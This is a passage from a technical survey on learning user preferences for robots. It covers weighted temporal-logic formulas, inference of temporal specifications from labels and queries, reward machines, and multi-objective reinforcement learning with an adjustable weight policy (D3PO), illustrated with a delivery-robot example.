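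Karagulle and colleagues compared this guarantee with ordinary preference learning. They trained models on one participant's answers to 50 comparisons between lawful ways of approaching a stop sign, then tested them on 100 pairs in which one of the two cars broke the rule. A Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one trajectory, chose the lawful car in 40 per cent of the pairs. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, did so in 31 per cent. The weighted formula did so in every pair, as the guarantee requires. When the researchers added 50 comparisons with unlawful cars to the training data, the other two methods improved to 87 and 100 per cent respectively. A conventional learner can therefore learn the rule from enough examples of violations, but someone has to produce realistic ones, and a perfect score on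 50 test pairs does not rule out mistakes on other pairs.

The guarantee is only as good as the formula. If the expert sets the minimum distance at 20 centimetres, a run in which the robot passes at 21 centimetres outranks one in which it passes at 19, however much better the second run is in every other way. If a user prefers a run that violates the formula to one that satisfies it, no weights can reproduce that answer, so the algorithm fits as many of the other answers as it can.

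Rules that require an exact value cause a problem. "The speed is zero" translates into two predicates, speed ≥ 0 and −speed ≥ 0, and the smaller of the two margins is never above zero. A car that stops perfectly scores 0, and since any weight times 0 is 0, all perfect stops tie. Karagulle and colleagues replace the speed condition with a yes-or-no signal whose value is plus infinity when the car stands still and minus infinity otherwise. The score of a lawful run then depends only on the other requirements, so it can differ between perfect stops.

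### A preference that no weights can express

In the table, D has larger margins than A on both requirements. They remain larger under any positive weights, so D's smaller weighted margin exceeds A's and D ranks higher. An owner might still prefer A, perhaps because D gets its extra metre of clearance by squeezing along the opposite wall, or arrives so early that nobody is there to take the parcel. Learning weights from comparisons cannot capture this preference, because a larger margin never lowers the formula's score.

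The weights also do not set an ordinary exchange rate between requirements. Under weights of (1, 3), B scores 1 because of its clearance, and it would still score 1 if it arrived an hour early. In a reward that adds up weighted terms, each extra minute would raise the total, and enough of them could make up for a lost metre. Taking the smaller margin prevents a large surplus on one requirement from offsetting a deficit on another. The safety proof depends on this, but it also means that surpluses a user may care about do not raise the score.

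Even so, weights can correct the worst rankings that plain clearance produces. The robot that waited in a cupboard until the building emptied had the best clearance of all. If the formula includes a deadline and the robot only just met it, a low enough weight on the deadline ranks its run last among the acceptable ones.

### Finding the best weights

The goal is to find positive weights that reproduce as many of the user's comparisons as possible. Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number changes no ranking, so the search can stay within a bounded range. The search is still difficult because a small change in a weight may have no effect until a different requirement has the smallest value. Karagulle and colleagues' earlier paper mostly used random search, drawing 1,000 settings and keeping the best. Their gradient method, which follows the slope of a smoothed version of the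 score, gave similar results on one driving task and was too slow to finish on another.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search for weights into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which all constraints are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle such programs well, and a solver that runs to the end proves that no other weights fit more comparisons. The original problem is not linear, because nested operators multiply unknown weights together. For example, the margin of a predicate inside an "and" inside an "always" is multiplied by two unknown weights. The paper removes these products in three steps.

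1. Pruning deletes the parts of the formula that cannot affect a given trajectory's score. Take "at some moment from 3 to 5, the signal is between 0 and 5", and a signal with the values −1, 4 and 2 at those moments. The margins are −1, 1 and 2. "Eventually" takes the largest, and since weights cannot change signs, the −1 can never be the largest. The program can drop that moment and its weight for this trajectory. For a trajectory that violates the formula, the positive parts are the ones that drop out.
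2. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, since log(w × m) = log w + log m. The margin m is a known number, so its logarithm is too, and the program solves for v = log w. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, which is why the pruning has to come first: afterwards all the remaining margins have the same sign. If they are all negative, the program uses their absolute values and exchanges minimum and maximum.
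3. The program then adds variables that can only be 0 or 1. Some of them mark which term is the smallest or largest at each operator, and one for each comparison marks whether the weights put the two trajectories in the user's order. The solver maximizes the number of comparisons in the right order.

For the comparison "A is better than B" in the delivery example, the condition on the unknowns v₁ and v₂ is

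min(v₁ + 0.69, v₂) > min(v₁, v₂ + 1.10),

where 0.69 and 1.10 are the logarithms of 2 and 3. It holds whenever v₂ is larger than v₁, which is the same result as before. The logarithm preserves order, so the best weights for the transformed problem are also the best for the original one, and Karagulle and colleagues prove that pruning does not change them either.

The same program also accepts rankings and demonstrations. A ranking of 20 trajectories becomes 190 pairwise comparisons. For demonstrations, the program searches for weights that score the demonstrated trajectories highly.

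### Tests on a robot and on Formula 1

The robot test used a simulated vehicle in a 10-by-10-unit field. The vehicle had to visit either of two regions in the first ten seconds and reach a third in the next ten, without leaving the field or entering an unsafe square in the middle. The researchers drew ten random sets of weights, generated a trajectory for each, and paired the trajectories to make five comparisons. They learned weights from the five preferences, then repeated the process with one preference reversed and with all five reversed. Each learned set of weights produced a visibly different route, and all three routes completed the task.

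Karagulle and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preference. But they constructed the preferences themselves, so no user could say whether a route was the one they wanted. The formula also has more than 60 weights, because the temporal operators have one for each moment, and five comparisons leave most of them undetermined. Reversing a single answer changes the route, so a user who presses the wrong button would change it too.

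The Formula 1 test is larger and uses real data. The aim was to learn a formula that ranks the cars in a race by finishing order. The formula joins five requirements with "and", covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times (corrected for fuel and pit stops) and the length of pit stops. The limits are loose (any starting position down to 20th satisfies the second requirement, for example), so most of the ranking has to come from the margins and weights.

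The researchers trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 Monza Grands Prix and tested on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race. Accuracy is the share of car pairs that the formula puts in the right order. The solver started from the best of 10,000 random settings and ran for up to four hours to improve on it. For comparison, the researchers repeated the random search alone 1,000 times, and the table gives its mean and standard deviation. They ran everything with and without the cars that failed to start or finish, and again with a formula that omitted lap times.

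| Formula | Method | Finishers only: training | Finishers only: test | All cars: training | All cars: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6% | 82.5 ± 2.6% | 81.2 ± 0.8% | 78.8 ± 10.4% |
| Full | Integer program | 92.9% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Without lap times | Random sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7% | 82.5 ± 2.5% | 81.3 ± 0.8% | 78.9 ± 10.0% |
| Without lap times | Integer program | 93.9% | 81.7% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

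The integer program fitted the training races better than random sampling in every case, by 4 to 9 percentage points, but little of this advantage carried over to the 2025 race. Among the finishers, random sampling scored 82.5 per cent on that race and the integer program 81.7. With all cars and the full formula, the integer program led by 6.5 points, less than one standard deviation of the random results. Without lap times it overfitted badly, scoring 90.2 per cent in training and 64.7 per cent in the test, well below random sampling. Karagulle and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a more representative formula. A user would have to know that the formula was unrepresentative, though, and the high training score suggested otherwise.

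The training figures also suggest that the solver may not have found the best weights. A large enough weight removes a satisfied requirement from the minimum, so the full formula should be able to fit the races about as well as the one without lap times. But with all cars, its fit was 85.3 per cent, against 90.2 per cent without lap times. The four-hour limit may be the reason, since the program's guarantee applies only if the solver finishes, or the penalty on large weights may have kept the solver from choosing them.

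A weighted formula has the advantage that people can read it. Among cars that finished, the learned weights made starting position most important, followed by lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. With all cars included, lap times came first and laps completed second, which makes sense when some cars drop out. The racing example, which the researchers present as a proof of concept, shows that the method can handle long, noisy records. However, finishing order is a fact about a race, and a person's preferences need not follow any such pattern.

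### How many rankings a formula can produce

In the delivery example, weights can put A, B and D in only three of their six possible orders, because D always beats A. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this limitation in general in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They call a formula rank-realizable on a set of trajectories if, for every possible order of the set, some choice of weights produces that order. A formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set on which it is rank-realizable.

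Their first example uses the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four points, (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). No point is higher than another on both coordinates, so the problem with A and D does not arise. Even so, they count only 7 of the 24 possible orders as reachable. The correct number seems to be 6, because only the ratio of the two weights matters. As the ratio changes, each of the six pairs of points swaps places once, and two of the swaps happen at the same ratio, so the order changes only five times.

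Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 orders reachable. "φ or φ" accepts the same trajectories as φ, but it has more weights, which can be set so that a separate weight determines the score of each of the four points. Joining the copies with "and" also adds weights, but it does not help here.

The general test in the 2026 paper uses the same idea. It checks whether some choice of weights gives every trajectory a score of exactly 1, with each score determined by a different predicate at a particular moment. If such weights exist, slightly raising or lowering the weight of each of those predicates can put the trajectories in any order. The first four of the paper's seven theorems prove that this condition is sufficient and that a mixed-integer linear program can check it. The other three extend the program to choose the trajectories as well, which gives a lower bound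 on the rank-capacity.

The sign rule puts every safe trajectory before every unsafe one, so a set containing both has fewer possible orders. With three safe and two unsafe trajectories, at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 orders are possible. Trajectories that score zero always tie.

Karagulle and colleagues applied the test to the robot in the square field. The robot's formula failed the test on a set of 12 trajectories, probably because several of them were nearly identical. The failure does not prove that any order is unachievable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Proving that would require checking the 12! possible orders, about 479 million. The same formula has a rank-capacity of at least 45, the largest set the solver could handle in an hour. However, those 45 trajectories need not obey the laws of motion, so a real robot may be able to follow far fewer.

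The researchers also measured how repetition affects capacity. For the formula "at every step, at least one of two quantities is non-negative", with a horizon of 3, the lower bound on capacity was 6 for the formula alone, 12 for two copies joined by "or" and 24 for four. With another formula, joining copies with "or" left the bound unchanged, while "and" doubled it. They have no general rule for when repetition helps.

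A new predicate can make A score higher than D, but copies cannot, because every copy still rewards larger margins. Suppose the expert extends the delivery formula φ to "φ, or φ with a clearance margin of at most 2.5 metres". The addition accepts nothing that φ would reject. If the first alternative has a weight of 0.1 and all other weights are 1, A scores 0.5 and D scores 0.2, while C remains negative. An expert can therefore allow for a preference for moderate clearance without loosening the safety rule, but only if they anticipate that someone might have that preference.

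More capacity is not always better, because a formula that can reproduce any ranking of 45 trajectories can also reproduce one that the user gave carelessly. The overfitted Formula 1 weights show that a good fit may be a poor guide to the next race.

### From weights to behaviour

A learned formula ranks trajectories but does not produce them. Karagulle and colleagues deliberately keep these tasks separate. Their 2025 paper describes the weighted formula as a statement of what the user wants, independent of any particular agent or environment. A planner then searches for a trajectory with a high score. In Mehdipour and colleagues' version, the planner maximizes the weighted score minus a penalty for control effort, while keeping the score positive. On a symmetrical field with two regions to choose from, the planner sent the robot to whichever region had twice the other's weight, after about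 1.2 seconds of computation. Such a planner needs a model of how the robot moves, which a reinforcement learning agent usually does not have.

No published work appears to train a reinforcement learning agent on weights learned from comparisons in this way. The closest research learns from demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses STL formulas to rank demonstrations by quality and builds a reward from the ranking. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) adds weights. The expert supplies several formulas, and the algorithm orders them by how well the demonstrations satisfy each one. Three formulas in a clear order get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The method assumes that people demonstrate best what they care about most, which may be wrong if what they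 care about is hard to do.

Puranic and colleagues add the weighted margins together instead of taking the smallest, so the sign proof no longer applies. If the demonstrators satisfied the deadline better than the clearance rule, the deadline would get a weight of about 0.73 and the clearance rule about 0.27. With the margins in the table, the unsafe trajectory C would then score 3.5 and the safe trajectory A only 1.3. The method also scales all margins to a common range, gives negative reward to states in demonstrations that violate the task, and favours policies that satisfy the formulas evenly. These steps make it less likely that an unsafe trajectory will outscore a safe one, but they do not rule it out.

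A score for a whole run is also an awkward reward for an agent that learns step by step. *Video2STL* (2026), which trains robots on temporal formulas generated by a vision-language model, notes that the robustness of long formulas is not always suitable as frequent feedback. It computes each formula's robustness over a short window of recent history, rescales it to lie between −1 and 1, and averages the results without weighting them by a user's preferences.

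Even with a workable reward, the safety guarantee would not automatically hold, because it applies to single trajectories and reinforcement learning maximizes an average. Under weights of (3, 1), a policy that always produces A scores 1, while one that produces B in 90% of runs and C in 10% averages 2.55. The agent would choose the second policy and come too close to someone in 10% of runs, even though the formula ranks C below everything else in the table.

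## Learning the formula itself from examples and questions

Refinement, repair and learned weights all start from a written formula. Most owners of a delivery robot could not write one, and an expert who writes it for them may leave out something they care about. A third group of researchers therefore has a program infer the formula. The user labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, demonstrates the task or answers questions, and the program returns a formula that fits. Because a formula is short and has an exact meaning, the user or an engineer can check it before an agent trains on it. However, people also misread temporal logic.

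### Two formulas for the same six runs

Suppose the delivery robot can chime, and its owner wants it to announce itself before it arrives. The program sees each run as a trace, a record of which facts were true at each step. Here there are only two facts, whether the robot chimes and whether it is at the door, and a dash means neither. The owner labels six traces:

| Trace | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
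| 1 | chime, door | accepted |
| 2 | chime, –, door | accepted |
| 3 | –, chime, door | accepted |
| 4 | –, door | rejected |
| 5 | –, – | rejected |
| 6 | door, chime | rejected |

At least two formulas fit all six labels:

- F (chime ∧ F door): at some step the robot chimes, and at that step or later it is at the door.
- ¬door U chime: at some step the robot chimes, and it is not at the door at any step before that. (U stands for "until".)

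The second formula does not require a delivery, so a robot can satisfy it by chiming and then staying where it is. This formula is also the shortest one that fits the table. It has three symbols if ¬door counts as one, while the first formula has five. A program that looks for the shortest formula would therefore return the wrong one.

The program still needs a rule for choosing a formula. Without a limit on length, it could write one that lists every difference between the accepted and rejected traces. That formula would fit the labels perfectly but be useless for any new run.

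### Searching for the shortest formula

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) gave what they believed to be the first method for finding a shortest formula without a template from the user. They turn the question "does any formula with n parts fit these labels?" into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. Some variables specify which symbol or operator stands at each position in the unknown formula and how the positions connect. Others record whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each trace. The constraints encode the meaning of the operators and require the whole formula to be true of every accepted trace and false of every rejected one. The search starts with n = 1 and raises n until the solver finds a solution.

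Neider and Gavran wanted to help engineers understand faulty systems, so their examples were program logs rather than anyone's preferences. They tested the method on 192 artificial samples, and it often timed out on samples whose traces totaled more than about 2,000 steps. A faster variant finds formulas for small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. With the default settings it never timed out, but its formulas were 1.41 times as long on average.

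Several formulas can tie for shortest, and Neider and Gavran had no rule for choosing among them. Their program can list further formulas that fit, but the labels give no basis for choosing one over another. The learning is passive because the program works with whatever examples it receives.

### Asking about traces on which the candidates disagree

One more label would separate the two formulas for the delivery robot. If the owner rejects a run in which the robot chimes and then stops, that rules out ¬door U chime. Choosing such runs for the owner to label is a form of active learning. The classic algorithm, Dana Angluin's L* from 1987, uses two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete hypothesis and asks the teacher to confirm it or give a counterexample, which is hard for someone who cannot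 write formulas.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do without equivalence queries. Their program works as follows:

1. The teacher labels some initial traces, ten in the main experiments. The program then enumerates all formulas up to a size limit, apart from some redundant forms, and keeps those that fit the labels. One of the shortest becomes the hypothesis.
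2. The program picks another candidate, the rival, and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. It tries a pool of short traces first. If none of them works, it searches step by step through longer ones, keeping track of what each formula still requires of the rest of the trace.
3. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the program drops the rival without asking anything. Otherwise it asks the teacher to label the trace.
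4. Either answer refutes one of the two formulas. The program removes every candidate that conflicts with the new label, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.

The loop ends when no remaining candidate disagrees with the hypothesis on any trace. In one example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one stage, the hypothesis required only that a delivery eventually follow each pickup. The program presented the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" to the teacher, who rejected it, so the program replaced the hypothesis with the rival candidate, which was the intended formula.

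Roy and Huang prove that the final hypothesis is equivalent to the intended formula if that formula is within the size limit and the program compares all rival formulas. The number of questions after the initial sample is smaller than the number of non-equivalent candidates. This bound is of little use when there are millions of candidates, but the experiments needed far fewer questions. They covered 36 target formulas with five random seeds each. For 20 targets, the program could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to four small simulated worlds (an office, a taxi and two rooms with a locked door), where it asked only about sequences that could occur. The program found an equivalent formula in all 180 runs. Including the initial sample, it needed an average of 16.2 labels for the unrestricted targets and 12.5 for those in the simulated worlds.

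Labelling 16 short runs is not much work, but the labels came from a program that evaluated the target formula, so they were never wrong. A single wrong label could make the learner permanently discard the formula the user has in mind, because it removes every candidate that conflicts with a label. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and wrong labels to future work.

They also set the size limit one above the true size of each target, which a real user would not know. Raising the limit takes much more computation. With a limit of 8, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about 8 seconds per run. With a limit of 9, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The formula for the delivery robot's task and the rule against hitting anyone, G ¬hit ∧ F (chime ∧ F door), already has size 8.

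Comparing fewer rivals is risky. When the program stopped as soon as it had no question to ask about the three shortest rivals, it still succeeded in 92 of 100 unrestricted runs but in only 40 of 80 in the simulated worlds. Random checks afterwards did not help much in those worlds. Across all the orders in which Roy and Huang had the program compare rivals, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed 21. In theory, if 60 random traces all agree with the final formula, one can be 95 per cent confident that it misclassifies at most 5 per cent of traces drawn in the same way. The formulas that passed misclassified at most about 0.2 per cent of random runs, but that figure would give little reassurance to a user who cares about a rare situation, such as a person stepping out of a doorway.

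The teacher can also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the program used correct hints about the type of requirement to narrow the search, the average number of labels fell to 14.6 for the unrestricted targets and 10.5 in the simulated worlds. Wrong hints cut the success rate to 74 of 100 and 43 of 80, respectively. They did not cause this drop when the program compared all rival formulas and used the hints only to decide which to try first.

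A successful search identifies the formula only for the world in which it took place. In the taxi world, "the passenger eventually arrives" and "the taxi picks up the passenger, who then arrives" are true of the same possible runs, because nobody can arrive without being picked up. No question can distinguish the two formulas there, but they would differ in a city where passengers can walk.

### Wrong labels and strict guesses

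Real labels contain mistakes. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, a 2021 paper, uses MaxSAT, which satisfies as many constraints as possible instead of all of them, so a formula can fit most of the labels and ignore a few. However, the solver cannot distinguish a mistaken label from a rare but genuine exception.

Another remedy is to ask easier questions. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people are relatively bad at labelling single examples and more accurate when they compare two, although a comparison carries less information. The paper's method mixes both kinds of question. It assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one, so if the user accepts run A and prefers run B to it, B must be acceptable too. In a test with a robot that had to dry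 off between water and its charging point, avoiding one label took about two extra comparisons. The method can also detect contradictory answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and drop them or ask again. It cannot detect a wrong answer that is consistent with the others. Here too, a program answered the questions in place of a person.

A robot can assign a probability to each candidate formula instead of settling on one. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), every candidate uses "and" to join clauses of three kinds: things that must always hold, things that must happen eventually, and the order in which they must happen. If a demonstration satisfies two candidates, the one with more clauses becomes more probable relative to the other, by a factor of 2 for each extra clause. The reasoning is that a demonstration is less likely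 to satisfy many clauses by accident.

This makes the robot tend to guess formulas that are too strict. If an owner demonstrates the same delivery five times and happens to use the left-hand door each time, a candidate formula that requires that door gains a factor of 2⁵ = 32 over one that doesn't. In simulations, robots that learned only from demonstrations often became confident in the wrong formula.

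Shah, Wadhwania and Shah therefore have the robot perform the task in the way it is most unsure about, then ask the teacher whether that was acceptable. Suppose a table-setting robot is sure that it must put out the bowl and leave the fork, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it must put out the plate before the bowl. Putting out the plate and then the bowl would satisfy the formula with or without the plate requirement, so the robot would learn nothing from the teacher's approval. If it puts out only the bowl, the teacher's answer will show whether the plate is required.

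They tried this with 27 people, who each taught a robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three verdicts. Every robot then set the table correctly in all its test runs. But in 11 of the 27 cases, the formula the robot rated most likely was not the intended one, though in six of those it was off by only one clause. A robot that follows too strict a formula can still behave acceptably, so its success does not show that it has learned the right formula. The researchers told participants what the finished table should look like, so the study tested whether people can teach a task they are given, not whether they can convey their own wishes.

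### Reward machines

A learned formula must be converted into a reward before an agent can train on it. A common way to do this is with a reward machine, an automaton that follows a run and gives reward according to what has happened so far. It has a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them when an event occurs, and a reward for each state or move. The delivery robot's machine needs three states. It starts in "not announced", moves to "announced" when the robot chimes, and then moves to "delivered" when the robot is at the door. This last move gives a reward of 1.

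The machine supplies the memory that an ordinary reward lacks. If the policy takes both the robot's position and the machine's state as input, the reward again depends only on the current situation, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

An agent can also learn a reward machine from experience when it does not know the rule that determines its rewards. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) searches for a machine that splits a task into parts, each of which the agent can solve without memory. In three partially observable environments, this method clearly outperformed A3C, PPO and ACER, three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

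Most methods for learning formulas or machines need a list of events and a function that recognises them. If the list contains only "chime" and "door", no number of labels will reveal that the owner likes the robot to be quiet. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, remove this requirement by learning the events and the machine together. A neural network turns each observation into probabilities p₁, p₂, … for a set of unnamed symbols. The machine's state is also a list of probabilities, q, which changes at every step:

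qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ (qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ), and the predicted reward is rₜ = qₜ R.

Tⱼ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when symbol j occurs, and R links states to rewards. Because every part is differentiable, ordinary neural network training can adjust the network, the tables and R until the predictions match the rewards the agent received. Another setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the result behaves more like an ordinary automaton.

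Dewidar and Umili tested this on eight tasks, such as visiting one item and then another while avoiding a third. The agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. It generally earned more reward during training than an agent with a recurrent neural network, the usual way to give an agent memory. Its advantage was largest on tasks with forbidden items, where each violation brought an immediate penalty. Giving the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. The researchers set the number of symbols to the correct value, 5, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real uses.

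They present the learned automata as easier to explain than a recurrent network, but they measured only reward. A user who wants to check an automaton must first work out what each unnamed symbol stands for. The method also needs an environment that already provides the right rewards, so it can uncover the structure of an existing reward but can't be used to learn what an owner wants.

Learning from behaviour does not require rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a reward machine from an optimal policy without access to any rewards or the machine's states. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) estimates how probable each yes-or-no specification is, given a set of demonstrations. Both methods need a person or agent that already performs the task well.

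### Acceptable or better

The owner of the delivery robot accepts both the corridor and the side passage, so a perfect learner would return a formula that allows both. Asking her more questions about what is acceptable would not reveal that she prefers the passage. If she rejected runs through the corridor to express that preference, the learner would return a formula that prohibits the corridor, which has the same drawback as a stricter shield.

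Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ask for comparisons, but use them only to separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior. In one of their examples, a new car asks its owner about comfortable driving and learns the longest journey and the smallest distance to other cars that she will tolerate. Any two journeys within those limits count as equally good in the learned specification, even if the owner has told the car which one she prefers.

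Probabilities over formulas produce graded scores, since a run can be 70 per cent likely to be acceptable. These scores measure the robot's uncertainty, so once the owner has made clear that two routes are acceptable, both score 100 per cent.

Formulas with degrees of truth come closer. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give each fact a value between 0 and 1 and combine the values much as robustness does. In their experiments, the resulting rewards did at least as well as those from yes-or-no formulas, and sometimes better, because the agent received credit for partial progress. However, a designer writes these formulas and decides how to measure each fact. The degrees would match the owner's preferences only if the designer knew those preferences, or if someone learned weights for the formula from the owner's comparisons.

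A reward machine can rank acceptable runs directly if it has more than two reward values, for example 1 for a delivery through the side passage, 0.5 for one through the corridor and 0 for anything else. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns such machines largely from a teacher's comparisons. REMAP adapts L*, which keeps a table of the correct output for each sequence of events it has queried. REMAP isn't given these outputs, so it fills the table with variables. If the teacher considers two sequences equally good, REMAP merges their variables, and if the teacher prefers one, it records an inequality. Once the table is complete enough to define the machine's states and transitions, a solver finds reward values that satisfy all the inequalities.

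Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine and that the number of questions grows polynomially. The proof assumes a teacher who ranks all sequences consistently and can answer equivalence queries. When the machine is wrong, the teacher must also supply the correct reward for the counterexample. Ranking runs requires only the right order, and they define a weaker test that checks only that, but their proofs use exact values. An owner would therefore have to know that a delivery through the corridor is worth 0.5, which is the same kind of number as the penalty p that she could not supply at the start.

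## Weighting several rewards in one adjustable policy

A fourth group of researchers lets the owner of the delivery robot choose the reward weights after training. The designer keeps each objective as a separate reward, and the agent learns one policy that takes these weights as an input. The owner can then adjust the weights with a slider, watch what the robot does, and adjust them again without retraining.

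### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. The delivery robot's penalties, for example, can be split into a "time" reward of −1 per second and a "courtesy" reward that penalizes closeness to people. Its returns are then (−60, −5) in the main corridor and (−90, 0) in the side passage.

The user supplies a weight ωᵢ for each objective. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent tries to maximize

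ω₁G₁ + ω₂G₂ + … + ω_d G_d,

where Gᵢ is the expected return on objective i. If the weight on time is w, the corridor scores −60w − 5(1 − w) and the side passage −90w, so the side passage wins when w is below 1/7. At w = 1/7, courtesy has six times the weight of time, which is the old threshold of p = 6. The weights contain the same information as p, but the owner can set them once the robot is running.

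One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. The corridor and the side passage are both on the front. A detour with returns of (−95, −3) is not, because the side passage is both faster and more courteous.

Researchers usually compare algorithms by two measures:

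- Hypervolume is the volume (with two objectives, the area) of the region between a fixed reference point and the front. With the reference point (−100, −10), the corridor covers a rectangle of 40 × 5 = 200. The side passage covers 10 × 10 = 100, but 50 of that overlaps with the corridor's rectangle, so a policy that can take either route has a hypervolume of 250.
- Expected utility is the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot that always picks the better route averages −32.1.

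A robot that takes the corridor whatever the weights are averages −32.5, so a good expected utility is weak evidence that the slider works.

### How D3PO trains one policy for all weights

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present D3PO, the adaptation part of Ambadkar's programme. It modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects runs with the current policy and then makes the actions that turned out well more probable. PPO measures how well an action turned out by its advantage A, the difference between the return that followed it and the return the policy usually gets from that state. It writes ρ for the action's new probability divided by its old one, and maximizes the average of

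min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" replaces ρ by the nearest limit if it is outside the range. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20 per cent more probable, there is nothing to gain by raising its probability further. This stops a single batch of runs from changing the policy too much.

D3PO extends PPO to several objectives as follows:

1. It draws random weights ω for each run, gives them to the policy as an input, and records the reward vector at every step.
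2. A second network, the critic, predicts the return on each objective separately and without weighting. The critic also takes ω as an input, because future returns depend on how the policy behaves under those weights. Comparing its predictions with what happened gives one advantage per objective, A₁ to A_d, which D3PO normalises to a similar scale.
3. It computes PPO's clipped term for each objective: Lᵢ = E[min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)].
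4. Only then does it apply the user's weights, which gives ω₁L₁ + … + ω_d L_d.
5. It changes ω slightly to get a second set of weights, ω′, and computes a diversity penalty, D = E[(KL(π(·|s, ω) ‖ π(·|s, ω′)) − α‖ω − ω′‖₁)²].

Training minimizes −(ω₁L₁ + … + ω_d L_d) + λD. The penalty D is meant to prevent the policy from settling on one compromise and ignoring its weights. In the last step, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and ‖ω − ω′‖₁ is the total change in the weights. For example, changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a total change of 0.2. With α = 1, the penalty is then zero if the divergence between the two action distributions is also 0.2, and 0.04 if the policy behaves identically under both sets of weights.

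The penalty applies even where no change in behaviour is useful. The delivery robot should take the corridor at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, yet D favours a difference between the two. The penalty also does not measure whether the behaviour changes in the direction the user wants. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the reward terms to outweigh the penalty when few distinct behaviours are worthwhile, and they use a small λ of 0.01.

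### What weighting after clipping changes

Earlier methods based on PPO combine the objectives before clipping. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that this destroys information when objectives conflict. For example, if an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on another, equal weights give a combined advantage of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05, although the weighted magnitudes add up to 0.95. In their experiments, combining the objectives early cancelled up to 65 per cent of the total magnitude, and the objectives' gradients pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps on the continuous control tasks.

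However, if the user really gives both objectives equal weight, the action really is worth only 0.05. Adding the terms up later does not prevent the cancellation either. As long as ρ stays within its limits, clipping has no effect, and the gradient with late weighting is

0.5 × 1 × ∇ρ + 0.5 × (−0.9) × ∇ρ = 0.05∇ρ,

which is what early weighting gives. Ambadkar and colleagues prove this equality for any number of objectives. For the same advantages, any benefit of late weighting must therefore come from clipping or normalising each objective separately.

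Clipping makes a difference when other updates have already pushed ρ above 1.2. Early weighting then gives a zero gradient, because the action's combined advantage is positive and ρ has passed its limit. Late weighting clips the +1 but not the −0.9, so the gradient is −0.45∇ρ and the action becomes less probable again. Ambadkar and colleagues consider this a valid learning signal that early weighting discards. Under the user's weights, though, the action is still slightly good. Separate clipping in effect keeps the policy closer to its previous version wherever objectives conflict. This may well make training steadier, but the proof shows only that the two gradients differ, not that late weighting is better.

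Normalising each objective also changes what the weights mean. If the time advantages typically vary by 20 points and the courtesy advantages by 2, dividing each by its spread gives a point of courtesy ten times as much influence, relative to a point of time, as the owner's weights imply. This keeps an objective with large numbers from dominating training, but a weight of 1/7 on time no longer means that one second near a person counts as much as six seconds of travel.

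### Results on simulated robots

Ambadkar and colleagues tested D3PO on seven tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a public collection of multi-objective problems, and on a simulated office building with 23 heating zones. They gave every algorithm 5 million steps on the six continuous tasks and 2 million on the two with discrete actions, and used five random seeds. The table compares D3PO with the best baseline for each measure. It omits the power of ten that hypervolumes in the same row share.

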